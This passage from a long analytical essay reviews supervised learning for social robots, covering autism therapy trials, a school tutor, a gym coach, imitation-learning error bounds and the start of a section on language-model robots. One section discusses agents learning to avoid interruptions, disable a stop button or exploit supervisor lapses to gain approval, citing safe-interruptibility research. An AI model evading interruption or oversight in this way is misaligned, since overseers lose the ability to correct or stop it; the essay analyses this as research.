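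1. The robot, a NAO, makes a gesture such as waving and tells the child "do like me".
2. Cameras and depth sensors around the table record the child, and software classifies the movement.
3. The software compares the movement with the expected one and proposes the next step of the script, such as praise or a correction.
4. The supervisor can refuse that step on a screen and choose another before the robot carries it out.
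5. If the child seems to have lost interest, the robot pauses the script, tries to win back the child's attention and then resumes.

A separate layer of software made the robot blink, shift slightly and look towards sounds. It reacted too quickly for anyone to approve these movements in advance, so DREAM in effect exempted them from approval.

Under this arrangement, therapists made most of the social decisions when they wrote the script, and the supervisor mainly had to catch the software's misreadings during the session. *DREAM Lite* (Mazel and Matu, 2021; first presented in 2019) describes a trained psychologist who corrects the software's interpretations where necessary. For example, if a child waves with his hand half hidden and the software misses it, she can stop the robot from telling him to try again. The software needed such checks because it recognised only 63.7% of facial expressions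 correctly under real-life conditions.

Accounts of the project differ on whether the robot also learned from these corrections. Mazel and Matu write that its decision software learned from the operator's feedback during therapy, but they do not report what it learned or how its behaviour changed. The consortium's 2019 overview describes the robot as following scripts. It presents SPARC as a method the project had "proposed" and includes a graph of expected results. The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026) calls the machine in the later trials a "learning robot", but reports learning only by the children. The robot in the trials therefore most likely followed a script under supervision, and none of these accounts includes a result showing that it learned from its therapist.

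The full system also probably didn't save any labour. In DREAM's early experiments, a mediator always sat with the child, whether the child's partner was a robot or a person. The full system also needed an assistant to control the robot, so a session with the robot took two adults, as many as a session with a human partner.

Mazel and Matu later simplified the system for schools and clinics. They removed the external sensors and gave the therapist a tablet to control the robot, so one adult could do the jobs of both therapist and operator. They acknowledge that removing the sensors greatly reduced the robot's ability to make decisions, which left it with less autonomy than the earlier version.

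### What the therapy trials found

DREAM began with a study of 11 children aged 3 to 5, using a robot under Wizard of Oz control. Each child had eight sessions with the robot and eight with a human therapist, in random order. The robot was at least as effective as the therapist for turn-taking, especially with children whose skills were low, and about as effective for joint attention. Most of the children could already imitate well, so their imitation had little room to improve.

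The consortium then randomly assigned 27 children to the supervised autonomous robot or to standard human treatment, and 21 had finished by 2019. Children in both groups improved at imitation and turn-taking but not at joint attention, and progress did not differ significantly between the groups. The consortium concluded that the robot could be as efficient as classical treatment, or more efficient. But a trial with 13 or 14 children in each group will usually miss any difference smaller than about one standard deviation, so the robot could still be noticeably worse or better than standard treatment.

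Daniel David and colleagues published the two larger trials in *Science Robotics* on 24 December 2025. According to HealthDay's *Robot assisted therapy beneficial for children with autism* (2026), the first included 69 children with an average age of 4.4 years and the second 63 children with an average age of 5.9. The first trial may include some of the children in the 2019 report, so it and that report should not count as independent evidence.

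| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Clinic | Portable set-up for schools or homes |
| Children | 69 | 63 |
| Sessions | 12, twice a week | 5 |
| Outcome compared with standard treatment | Equivalent | Equivalent |
| Further result | More engagement with the robot | Better imitation of a robot than of a human |

The Star reports that the researchers judged engagement in the first trial by signs such as smiling and eye contact. Byford's *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism* adds that the children seemed less likely to lose interest when the robot took part, and that a human therapist supervised it. Keeping a child's interest could help a therapist whose patient will not sit through an exercise, even if test scores come out the same.

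David and colleagues point out that neither trial included children who received no therapy. Twelve sessions at two a week take six weeks, and a four-year-old may improve in that time without treatment. Equal progress could therefore mean that both treatments worked or that neither added much. Other evidence supports standard treatment, which makes the first explanation more plausible for a full course of therapy. Equal progress after only five sessions is less convincing, because two treatments have little time to produce different results.

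The second trial may have involved even less therapy than its five sessions suggest. Mazel and Matu describe a five-session study of the simplified system in ten schools and other institutions in Cluj-Napoca. The first and last sessions were assessments, which left three therapy sessions of about 30 minutes each. The control group in that study waited two weeks and attended its usual lessons, whereas the control group in the published trial received standard treatment, so the researchers may have changed the design or run a different study.

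David and colleagues also present their results as relevant to reducing therapists' workload. However, the outcomes in the published summaries are the children's skills, symptoms and engagement, which don't show whether therapists had less to do. Four therapists who had used the full system for an average of six months told the consortium that automatic behaviour detection could lighten their work, but they also asked for more accurate recognition and a simpler system.

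The trials show that therapists can write down an exercise in enough detail for a supervised robot to deliver it acceptably. This approach suits imitation and turn-taking because the exercises have a fixed order and each response is more or less right or wrong. The Bristol group wanted the robot to learn because there is no such script for encouraging a tired adult on a treadmill.

### A fitness instructor teaches a robot coach

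Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues (2020), in *In-Situ Learning from a Domain Expert for Real World Socially Assistive Robot Deployment*, placed a Pepper robot beside a treadmill in a university gym for 11 weeks. Ten adults aged 26 to 60 joined, and nine stayed to the end. They followed Couch to 5km, a British health service programme that takes beginners from short runs to 30 minutes of continuous running in 27 sessions. The programme determined when the robot told people to run or walk. An instructor taught the robot everything else, including when to praise, joke, sympathise, ask how the runner felt or suggest a change of speed.

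The robot used an adapted version of the school robot's nearest-neighbour method that split each decision in two. One learner chose the type of action and another chose a style, which could be positive, challenging, sympathetic or neutral. A reward with a sympathetic style became praise, and a "social" action with a positive style became a joke. If the two choices did not fit together, the robot did nothing.

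Winkle and colleagues also gave a reward of 0 to actions that the instructor let through without responding, compared with 1 for actions he chose or confirmed and −1 for those he refused. In the 2017 baking experiment, such passive approval had counted for half as much as a command. With the change, the robot no longer learned to repeat mistakes that the instructor overlooked.

However, his silent agreement did not teach the robot to repeat good proposals either. It could even lower their expected reward, because the robot estimated the reward for each action from only the most similar stored example. Suppose he had once confirmed a piece of praise in a situation with a similarity of 0.90 to the present one, and later let the same praise pass in a situation with a similarity of 0.95. The second example is closer, so the expected reward for praise is 0.95 × 0 = 0 instead of 0.90. To teach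 the robot that a proposal was good, he had to press a button, which is the effort passive approval was meant to save.

Each participant went through three phases. In the first, eight sessions alternated between the learning robot under supervision and a robot that followed rules the instructor had helped to write. In the second, lasting 9 to 13 sessions, the instructor continued to teach the learning robot. In the third, the learning robot ran without his corrections for two sessions, and then the rule-following robot returned for comparison. Participants knew there were two differently programmed robots, labelled orange and purple, but not how they differed or when the instructor had stopped correcting the learning one.

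### What the coach learned

Winkle and colleagues conclude that the robot learned what to do and for whom, but not when.

For the first part, they compared the mix of actions in autonomous and supervised sessions and found it very similar. They did not report a statistical test of the similarity, and they caution that two good sessions can contain quite different actions because runners and training plans vary. They compared each action's share of the total, so the comparison does not show how often the robot acted, which is how the autonomous school robot had differed from its supervisor.

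For the second, they looked at two participants who, in the instructor's view, needed different support. The autonomous robot treated them differently ($p < 0.01$), while the rule-following robot gave both almost the same mix. This is good evidence of personalisation, although it comes from one pair whom the researchers chose for their contrasting needs.

The robot's failure to learn timing was more serious. It received a description of the situation twice a second and made a suggestion every time, because it never learned that doing nothing could be right. The adjustable threshold meant to limit its suggestions had no effect. The researchers had limited it to one proposal every 10 seconds to avoid flooding the instructor's tablet, and they raised the interval to 30 seconds for the autonomous sessions. A timer therefore partly controlled the robot's timing, which the robot was supposed to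 learn from the instructor.

Winkle and colleagues blame the simple algorithm and the lack of any way to represent "do nothing" as a choice. The formula for similarity suggests why timing in particular suffered. The robot compared the present situation $x'$ with a stored one $x$ by

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x'_i - x_i)^2.$$

The researchers started with 20 values and dropped two that described facial expressions, which left $n = 18$. They probably dropped them because the treadmill shook the camera and blurred the picture. Eight of the remaining values described the runner's personality, activity level and general engagement, and stayed the same in every session. Only one recorded the time since the robot's last action, as a fraction of a minute.

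Suppose the instructor once had the robot encourage a runner 40 seconds after its previous remark. If only 10 seconds have passed this time and all else is equal, the timing value differs by 0.5 and the similarity is $1 - 0.25/18 \approx 0.986$, so the robot treats the two moments as nearly identical. If the timing matches but the runner is different, and each of the eight personal values differs by 0.3, the similarity falls to 0.96. Changing the runner here lowers the similarity almost three times as much as the 30-second difference in timing, which is consistent with the robot having learned whom to act for but not when. The school robot had partly avoided this problem because its supervisor marked which features mattered.

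Winkle and colleagues compared the taught robot with a rule-following one, a kind of comparison the Plymouth trial lacked. They found the taught robot's behaviour more appropriate, and participants' comments support this finding. One said it gave more accurate feedback, such as telling them to slow down when they were really tired. Another found its encouragement well timed, often coming towards the end of a run.

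But the comparison favoured the taught robot, because participants had spent many more sessions with it and it had more actions. The rule-based robot could not joke or tell people to speed up, because the instructor considered both actions risky and could find no general rule for when to use them. This supports the idea that experts can judge cases for which they cannot state a rule. It is also unclear how much of the difference between the robots came from better choices and how much from the extra actions. In the autonomous sessions, the taught robot was free to use the actions that the instructor had thought too risky to automate by rule, though he stayed in the gym, which kept the physical risk low.

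### Workload in the gym and the school

The gym study gives no acceptance rate for the robot's proposals, so an exact comparison with the 29.2% in the Plymouth schools is impossible. Winkle and Senft later wrote that supervisors in both studies were still rejecting many proposals at the end of the teaching phase. Neither study therefore shows the decline in workload that SPARC's designers had predicted.

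| | School tutor | Exercise coach |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Psychology PhD student | Fitness instructor |
| People taught with | 25 children, once each | 10 adults, many times each |
| Teaching sessions | 25 | 151 |
| Values describing the situation | 210 | 20, later 18 |
| Who chose those values | Researchers | Researchers with the instructor |
| Proposals accepted | 29.2%, with no upward trend | Not reported; many still refused at the end |

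The gym result is more discouraging in one respect, because the conditions were better. The robot had six times as many teaching sessions as the one in Plymouth and far fewer values to learn from, and its supervisor had helped design it. He supervised it for about 75 hours, at about half an hour a session, compared with about three hours of play in Plymouth.

Even so, many refusals do not necessarily mean that the robot chose its actions badly. The 30-second interval came from a rate the instructor had settled on while testing the rule-following robot. If he wanted an action about every 30 seconds and received a proposal every 10, he had to refuse two in three even if all of them were well chosen. He also used fewer actions as the runs grew longer, while the robot kept proposing at the same pace. This would explain why both robots behaved in a seemingly appropriate way as soon as the supervisors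 stopped refusing their proposals, which Winkle and Senft find puzzling.

Another explanation is that a supervisor who can pick any action will sometimes replace an acceptable one with one they prefer. The instructor told the researchers that the robot's suggestions might not be what he would have said, but that this did not make them wrong. Winkle and Senft therefore ask whether the experts would have called the refused actions inappropriate if they had had no button for refusing them. Nobody has tested this, although it would be easy to show a supervisor recordings of refused and accepted proposals and ask which, if any, were unacceptable.

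### LEADOR: designing the robot with the expert

In the Plymouth trial, the researchers decided what the robot could perceive and do before the supervisor arrived. LEADOR, short for Led-by-Experts Automation and Design Of Robots, brings the expert in earlier. Winkle, Senft and Lemaignan derived the method in 2021 from the school and gym studies. It has five steps:

1. *Problem definition.* Researchers observe the place where the robot will work and talk to the people concerned. In the gym study, they went through mock exercise sessions with the instructor.
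2. *Interaction design.* Researchers and experts choose the robot, the scenario and the expert's long-term role. The instructor was to stay in the gym and give advice and help with stretching while the robot led the runs.
3. *System specification.* Together they define the robot's actions, its inputs and the interface for teaching it.
4. *Technical implementation.* Engineers build the actions, the sensing, the learning program and the interface, and test them with the expert.
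5. *Deployment and teaching.* The expert teaches the robot at work with the people it is meant for, sees what it intends to do, and decides when it is ready to act alone.

The third step is the main addition to SPARC. The instructor took one of the researchers through a mock session, choosing the robot's actions on a draft of the tablet interface and explaining his choices aloud. The two then watched the video and discussed what information about the runner might have guided him. He also wrote most of the robot's lines. The design work with him took 12.5 hours over six sessions.

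An expert who helps choose the inputs can notice that one is missing, such as a measure of the runner's breathing, before hundreds of examples are wasted.

Experts can also revise the design during the teaching phase. When the runs became harder, the instructor asked for a cool-down at the end of each session. The researchers added a walking instruction, and the instructor taught the robot how to behave during the cool-down before it operated autonomously.

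That episode also shows that the instructor still depended on engineers. He could request a cool-down and teach the robot how to support it, but he could not add it himself. Winkle and Senft describe the third step as something of a negotiation, in which he named the inputs and actions he wanted and the researchers judged what was feasible. Engineers also chose the similarity formula and set the timer, both of which affected how tactfully the robot behaved. LEADOR does not reduce this work. Winkle and Senft expect the technical work to take more effort than for a typical Wizard of Oz system, and possibly as much as for a robot that follows hand-written rules.

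Only the gym study provides evidence for the whole method, because the researchers in the school study did the first three steps without outside experts. No one has compared a robot designed this way with one that researchers specified and an expert only taught. The gym instructor's favourable opinion is weak evidence of the robot's quality, because he had designed it, taught it for months and come to see it as "more of a colleague than a tool". The people the robot coached had no part in its design, and Winkle and Senft consider the absence of such users from the design process a key limitation of both studies.

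### Few replications

The gym study is the nearest thing to a replication of the Plymouth trial. It used a different supervisor, robot and task, and adults instead of children, and the robot again reproduced much of its supervisor's behaviour. But it was not independent, because Lemaignan worked on both studies and the learning method was nearly the same. It also did not repeat the original measurements. The Plymouth trial measured the timing of the robot's actions and found a close match with the supervisor, whereas the gym robot failed to learn timing.

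Senft and colleagues had hoped that the school trial would be repeated with other supervisors, but none of the work described here does so. Other groups have pursued related ideas with their own methods. Andriella, Torras and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing CARESSER*, present a framework in which a robot learns on site to assist people from experts' knowledge and demonstrations, with cognitive therapy as an intended use. Tyshka and Louie, in *Interactive Task Learning for Social Robots*, report a pilot study of a more structured teaching method that needs less data, and note that few researchers have examined whether non-experts can use such systems. Both projects suggest that the problem interests people outside the original group, but neither tests SPARC.

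*The DREAM Dataset* (Billing, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2020) describes a public dataset from the therapy project's evaluation. Researchers can use it to study therapy sessions without recruiting more children, but they cannot learn from recordings how a new supervisor would respond to a robot's proposals.

The case for SPARC with real people therefore rests on two supervisors, each of whom taught one robot one job. The coach's trouble with timing could be due to the instructor, the algorithm, the inputs or the work of coaching. The two studies differ in all four, so comparing them cannot separate their effects.

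## What the robot does once supervision ends

In an average supervised session in Plymouth, the supervisor refused 42 of the robot's 59 proposals. In the autonomous sessions that followed, the robot carried out about 56 actions a session without anyone refusing them. The children played as well as before, so many of her refusals had probably not prevented any harm. Still, a robot's policy can differ this much from the behaviour people see under supervision.

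A robot that behaves well with a supervisor may behave badly without her because its mistakes take it into situations she never let it reach. It may also lack information she was using.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a robot learns to copy its supervisor and, in the situations her actions lead to, chooses a different action only 1% of the time. When the robot acts alone, it can still make many more than one mistake in 100 actions, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The 1% error rate holds only in situations like those in the training data. A mistake can cause distribution shift by taking the robot into a situation where it has no good example to copy and is likely to make another mistake.

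Let $\varepsilon$ be the robot's error rate in the supervisor's situations and $T$ the number of steps. Suppose each step receives a penalty between 0 and 1, where 0 means that nothing went wrong. In the worst case, which we assume here, the robot never recovers from its first mistake, so every later step receives a penalty of 1.

1. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon$, because until then the robot has done what the supervisor would have done and is still in her kind of situation.
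2. A first mistake at step $t$ costs at most $T - t + 1$, which covers that step and all the remaining ones.
3. Multiplying the chance by the cost and adding up over all steps gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le T^2\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the sum is 50.5. Ross and colleagues use the simpler bound $T^2\varepsilon$, which is uninformative here because it equals 100, the maximum possible cost over 100 steps. If mistakes in familiar situations are independent, the chance that the robot has gone wrong by step $t$ is $1 - 0.99^t$, and summing this over 100 steps gives an expected cost of about 37.

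Few real tasks are so unforgiving, but errors can multiply even when the learner sometimes recovers. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. In training it always receives the correct previous item, but in use it relies on its own last prediction. At an error rate of 1%, their formula for this example gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 steps.

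At the autonomous school robot's pace of 7.5 actions a minute, 100 actions take about 13 minutes. In the food game, errors had less time to build up because a round lasted less than two minutes, or about 14 actions, and the next one began with a new set of animals. If each new round also returned the robot to familiar situations, it would take about one wrong action per round in the worst case, or 7 over seven rounds instead of 37. But a new round does not undo a child's annoyance, and a robot that spends a whole school year with the same children cannot start over with them.

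### Correcting the learner where its mistakes lead

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert does the task, and a program trains a first policy on her choices.
2. The learner does the task and reaches whatever situations its own choices lead to.
3. The expert states what she would have done in each of those situations.
4. The program adds her answers to all the earlier data, trains a new policy and goes back to step 2. At the end, the researchers keep the policy that performs best in a separate test.

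Now let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To find the total cost, imagine that the expert does all $T$ steps, and then hand the steps over to the learner one at a time, starting with the first. A handover makes a difference only if the learner picks another action than the expert, which happens at an average rate of $\varepsilon$, and the difference costs at most $u$. The $T$ handovers together therefore add at most

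$$u\,T\,\varepsilon.$$

If a mistake affects only one step, then $u = 1$ and the bound for the example is 1. If the expert needs five steps to correct it, the bound is 5. If nobody can correct it, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is 100 again.

DAgger helps most when the robot's mistakes can be repaired. A poor hint in the food game does little harm, because the child tries it, fails and moves on. But a remark that makes a child distrust the robot may spoil the rest of the session, even if the robot chooses well afterwards.

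DAgger's guarantee requires the expert to judge every situation the learner reaches, and the number of training rounds to grow roughly in proportion to $uT$. The simplest version of the proof also assumes unlimited data in each round and a strongly convex error measure, roughly a bowl shape with a single lowest point. Most importantly, some policy available to the program must be able to imitate the expert well in all these situations, or $\varepsilon$ will stay high. Using 0.01 in both calculations makes them easy to compare, but a learner may well make more errors in the disordered situations it creates than in the orderly ones its supervisor reaches.

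DAgger also conflicts with the requirement that a social robot behave acceptably from the start, because in step 2 a half-trained learner chooses its own actions. In a classroom, a child would have to put up with those actions so that the supervisor could comment on them.

### What a veto hides from the robot

In SPARC, as in DAgger, the supervisor responds to choices the learner has made itself. Under DAgger the learner's mistake happens and the session continues from there, but a SPARC supervisor stops the mistake and the session follows her own choice instead. Apart from the errors she misses, the robot sees only the results of actions she found acceptable. Her vetoes can lower its error rate in those situations, but they give it no examples from the situations its mistakes would have caused, so the $uT\varepsilon$ guarantee does not apply.

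Suppose a child feeds an animal by accident, and the robot proposes to congratulate her. The supervisor vetoes this every time, so the robot has no examples of how a child reacts to undeserved praise. Later, working alone, it praises an accident, and the child looks puzzled and stops playing. In the robot's examples, children who had stopped playing were stuck and the supervisor encouraged them, so the robot says "keep going", which sounds like mockery. The supervisor might have known how to smooth things over, but she never needed to demonstrate it. The school robot could not have apologised in any case, because none of its seven types of action was an apology or a retraction.

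Two things may make this less of a problem in practice. Children often make mistakes, so a supervised robot still encounters situations that its own errors might have caused, such as starving animals and long pauses. The supervisor in Plymouth also let some unwanted actions through by accident. Whenever she then guided the robot back, it gained an example of recovery that it would not have had without her mistake.

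The school robot's threshold for making proposals also offered some protection, because it let the robot hold back in unfamiliar situations. But the robot measured familiarity only by the values the supervisor had marked. If she had marked the mouse's hunger and its distance from the wheat, the robot would treat a situation as familiar whenever those two values matched, even if everything else was new.

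The averages from the school trial cannot show whether the robot's errors built up, but observers' ratings of its remarks could show whether one misplaced remark made another more likely soon afterwards.

### Letting the learner stray

In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the learner drives a car until a human sees it entering a dangerous situation. She then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control to the learner. "HG" stands for "human-gated", because the human decides who is in control. The program records her actions only while she is driving, so the new examples show how to recover from the learner's own errors.

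One experiment compared the human-gated learner with DAgger and with plain copying on a two-lane road with stationary cars to weave between. All three methods started from a policy trained on 10,000 of the expert's actions and then received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. They therefore had nearly the same amount of data and differed mainly in the situations it came from. In simulation, the human-gated learner improved faster and more steadily than the others, as measured by collisions and road departures.

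The researchers also trained and tested the methods on a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver on board:

| Method | Collisions | Departures from the road |
|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| Human-gated DAgger | 0 | 0 |

Kelly and colleagues warn that the test on the real car was too small to support strong statistical conclusions. Together with the simulation, it supports the idea that a learner gains more from examples of recovery than from the same number of faultless demonstrations. They did not test a veto, so the experiment does not directly measure what SPARC loses by preventing mistakes.

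The method also does not transfer easily to tact. A car drifts towards the edge of the road before leaving it, which gives the driver a moment to correct it. A tactless remark comes without warning, and the child has heard it by the time the supervisor reacts. Kelly and colleagues call their method unsuitable where the expert cannot quickly recognise danger and respond.

A supervisor could still teach the robot to recover from mistakes without hurting children. In a few rehearsals, an adult could play the child, let the robot make mistakes and react as a child might, while the supervisor demonstrates what the robot should do next. With real children, the supervisor could deliberately let trivial errors pass, such as a slightly early "well done", and veto only remarks that might hurt. This would fit the standard set by Senft and colleagues, that behaviour must be acceptable but need not be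 perfect.

### Cues the robot cannot perceive

Kelly and colleagues distinguish the full state $x$, on which the expert acts, from the learner's observation $o = \mathcal{O}(x)$, which omits whatever the learner cannot sense. The difference may be small in driving, but in tutoring the missing information can determine which action is right.

The supervisor in Plymouth sat with each child through the first test, so she could know who had struggled. During the game she could hear a child's remarks and notice if a child seemed afraid of the robot. The robot's 210 values did not include test scores, what a child said or signs of fear.

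Two invented children, Ana and Ben, have each gone ten seconds without moving an animal, and their games are in the same state. The robot therefore receives the same 210 numbers, $s$, for both.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot receives | $s$ | $s$ |
| What the supervisor notices | She looks frightened of making a mistake | He mutters that he wants to work it out himself |
| What the supervisor chooses | Encourage | Wait |

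A policy that assigns one action to each state will be wrong about one of the two kinds of children. Choosing at random does not help. If the two kinds are equally common and the robot encourages with probability $q$, it is right with probability $q/2 + (1-q)/2$, which is one half whatever $q$ is.

Now suppose that 70% of these children are like Ana. The robot does best if it always encourages, and it is then wrong 30% of the time. If it imitates the supervisor's proportions instead and encourages at random in 70% of cases, it is wrong 42% of the time. More generally, the lowest error rate that any policy can reach for an observation $o$ is

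$$1 - \max_a P(a \mid o),$$

where $P(a \mid o)$ is the share of such cases in which the supervisor chooses action $a$. Ten thousand more demonstrations would give a more precise estimate of the 70%, but the error rate would stay at 30%. DAgger cannot lower it either, because the expert's corrections would contradict each other in the same way.

Nearest-neighbour matching would make the robot's behaviour erratic in this situation. If the robot proposes to encourage both children, the program stores one example with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of −1 for nearly the same state. When the robot meets the next silent child, some trivial difference, such as the position of a fly, may determine which example is closer.

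Memory widens the gap between the human teacher and the robot. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out that human teachers act on what they remember as well as what they see, so they may respond differently to the same state. A supervisor who saw Ben wave away a hint in the first round may leave him alone in the third. The school robot's fading record of recent events could not preserve an impression of a child's character.

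While the supervisor is present, she makes up for all this by vetoing actions such as the encouragement for Ben, so the session goes well and the gap shows only after she leaves. A warning sign during training would be that she keeps sometimes accepting and sometimes refusing the same action in the same kind of situation, however many examples the robot has stored.

The solution is to give the robot the missing cue, which is sometimes easy. The children took their tests on the same touchscreen as the game, so the engineers could have added the test score to the robot's inputs. Fear is harder to measure. DREAM's software recognised facial expressions 63.7% of the time. If a robot could tell Ana from Ben that reliably, and the two were equally common, its error rate would fall from 50% to about 36%. For some cues, it is better for the robot to ask the child whether she would like a hint.

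### Vetoes and learners that maximise reward

If a robot learns from rewards, vetoes can also change which task it learns to do. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside for a reward of 1. Its owners want it to fetch. But it rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside to protect it, which leaves it with no reward. Fetching now earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort.

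A robot might similarly learn to avoid its supervisor's interventions, for instance by disabling the stop button. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a small test of this. The program interrupts a simulated agent half the time when it enters a certain tile, but the agent can disable the interruption by stepping on a button. The agent earns the most reward by using the button, but the designers want it to ignore the button.

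Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if interruptions during training do not change what it finally learns to do when nobody interrupts it. Whether a learner has this property depends on how it values the next situation, $s'$. After receiving a reward $r$, standard Q-learning, which the 2017 baking experiment modified, moves its estimate for the last action towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

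while a similar method called Sarsa moves it towards

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}}),$$

where $a_{\text{next}}$ is the action that the robot actually takes next. If the robot is outside the warehouse and a person shuts it down, Q-learning still counts the best action it could have taken, which was to fetch a box for a reward of 1. Sarsa counts the shutdown. Leaving discounting aside, Q-learning values going outside at 1 and Sarsa values it at 0.5, so only Sarsa comes to prefer sorting at 0.6.

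Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. After an interruption, the program updates its estimate with an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the human imposed. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, without a table of values, are as easy to fix.

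These proofs hold only in the long run and under conditions that a classroom cannot meet. The learner must be able to reach every situation from any other, and must try every action in every situation infinitely often. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that the human therefore must not interrupt all the time, although the probability of an interruption may approach 1 as training goes on. The veto on a social robot is meant to block every insult, which prevents the robot from ever learning what an insult does.

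Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have already given the robot a correct reward function, so an interruption gives it no new information about what is good. Under SPARC, the robot is supposed to learn from the supervisor's vetoes. If it were indifferent to them in Orseau and Armstrong's sense, it would go on preferring the actions that its supervisor keeps stopping.

The school robot was supposed to learn from each refusal, so it was not indifferent to them. But it considered only the expected reward of its next action, so it had no reason to steer towards situations in which its supervisor would interfere less. It could still learn from her lapses. If she let more mistakes through while typing notes early in a session, the robot could learn to repeat those proposals in the kinds of situation that occur early on. A robot that planned ahead to maximise approval would have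 a reason to seek out such moments.

Unlike all these learners, a pure imitator has no reward to lose. Its program searches for the policy that best matches the supervisor's choices, and interruptions don't make any policy more valuable, so the imitator has no incentive to prevent or cause them. It might still act as though it had one if its examples came from people who hurry to finish a sentence before somebody cuts them off.

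Interruptions also affect which examples an imitator receives. Orseau and Armstrong note that deleting interrupted episodes from a learner's data is likely to introduce its own bias. If engineers removed every moment when the supervisor stepped in, the remaining examples would come mostly from children who are easy to teach. The robot would not resist its supervisor, but it would be badly prepared for the children with whom she had to step in most often.

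### Withdrawing supervision in stages

Both studies of SPARC with people ended supervision in a single step, and neither compared a sudden end with a gradual one.

Supervision can be withdrawn gradually by letting the expert act less and less often. In DAgger's optional schedule, the expert controls a share $\beta$ of the steps, chosen at random, and $\beta$ shrinks from one round of training to the next. Kelly and colleagues started their DAgger learner at $\beta = 0.85$ and multiplied this by 0.85 after each round, so by the fifth round the human controlled about 44% of steps. The learner's performance became unstable in the later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the human's driving got worse because the car responded to the steering only some of the time, which felt like a delay. A supervisor would probably have similar trouble if her tablet responded to her only at random, and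 the robot would occasionally make a remark to a child that the supervisor had tried to stop.

It makes more sense for the robot to act alone when it is likely to be right and to ask for help when it is not. Chernova and Veloso's 2009 system worked this way. It set its confidence limit from the typical distance between stored examples, which Kelly and colleagues criticise as arbitrary. In their own system, several neural networks learn the same task, and the system measures *doubt* by how much their answers differ. It records the doubt each time the human takes over and sets the limit to the average over the last quarter of these takeovers.

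In simulation, this limit separated safe situations from risky ones quite well:

| Starting situation | Collisions per km | Departures per km | Average length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt below the limit | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 seconds |
| Doubt above the limit | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 seconds |

The result shows that doubt can predict failure. But Kelly and colleagues used the limit only to assess the finished driver, and left to future work the use of it to decide when to hand over control. So the result does not show that a robot is safe to leave alone if it asks for help when in doubt.

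Setting the limit this way would also have failed in Plymouth. Human drivers take over because they see danger, but the school supervisor refused many proposals that she considered valid. The robot would have recorded low doubt when she refused them, which would have lowered the limit and made it ask for help far too often.

Requests for help work only against errors that the robot has some means of detecting. For a robot that learns from stored examples, the sources of error look quite different:

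| Source of error | Distance to the nearest example | Nearby examples | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The situation is new | Large | Few or none | Asking for a demonstration |
| The robot lacks a cue, as with Ana and Ben | Small | Contradict each other | A new sensor, or a supervisor who stays |
| The supervisor has often missed the same mistake | Small | Agree with each other | A review by somebody else |

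A robot that measures only how unfamiliar a situation is would classify Ana and Ben as familiar cases, because it has seen many silent children. It should also ask for help when similar examples support different actions. Neither check would reveal a mistake that the supervisor has repeatedly approved, because all the robot's evidence supports it.

The supervisor also has to be able to answer in time. If she has turned to the rest of the class, she first has to find out what the child is doing, and by then it may be too late for a hint. Passive approval would be dangerous here, because the robot asks when it has low confidence in its choice. For such requests, the robot should treat silence as a refusal and wait.

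How confident the robot should be before it acts alone depends on how much harm the action could do. The calculation used for the supervisor's refusals gives a threshold of 80% for a remark that, if wrong, could do four times as much harm as a missed opportunity, and 50% if the two are equally harmful. A school could therefore let the robot act without approval on one type of action at a time, starting with reminders of the rules and still requiring approval for any comment on the child's ability. This works only if the robot's stated confidence matches how often it is right, which the studies of SPARC did not measure.

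Before leaving, the supervisor could spend some sessions stopping only harmful actions and marking every action she would have refused. This would measure the robot's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, which is the $\varepsilon$ in the bound $uT\varepsilon$. Her marks would also give the robot corrections in those situations, as DAgger requires. If errors are independent, 300 consecutive actions without an objection would establish with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. At 56 actions a session, that would take between five and six sessions.

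The supervisor in Plymouth was in the room during the autonomous sessions anyway, so with the tablet she could have judged about 1,400 of the robot's actions.

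## Since 2022: pre-trained models, feedback from the public and continual learning

The robot in the Plymouth schools began with no stored examples, so it could propose nothing until its supervisor had shown it what to do. A robot built on a language model can propose a sensible remark the first time it meets a child. A language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of writing to predict text, and a vision-language model also accepts images. The writing includes many accounts of people being polite, rude, kind or embarrassed, so the model contains a lot of information about manners before anyone puts it in a robot. The supervisor no longer has to teach the robot from scratch, but she does have to find out which of its existing habits are wrong for the people it is with.

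### How a language model chooses an action

SayCan, a method that a team at Google published in 2022, gives the robot a fixed list of actions, each with a short description in words. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, explain how the robot picks one. It looks for the action $\pi$ with the highest value of

$$p(l_\pi \mid i)\; \cdot\; p(c_\pi \mid s, l_\pi).$$

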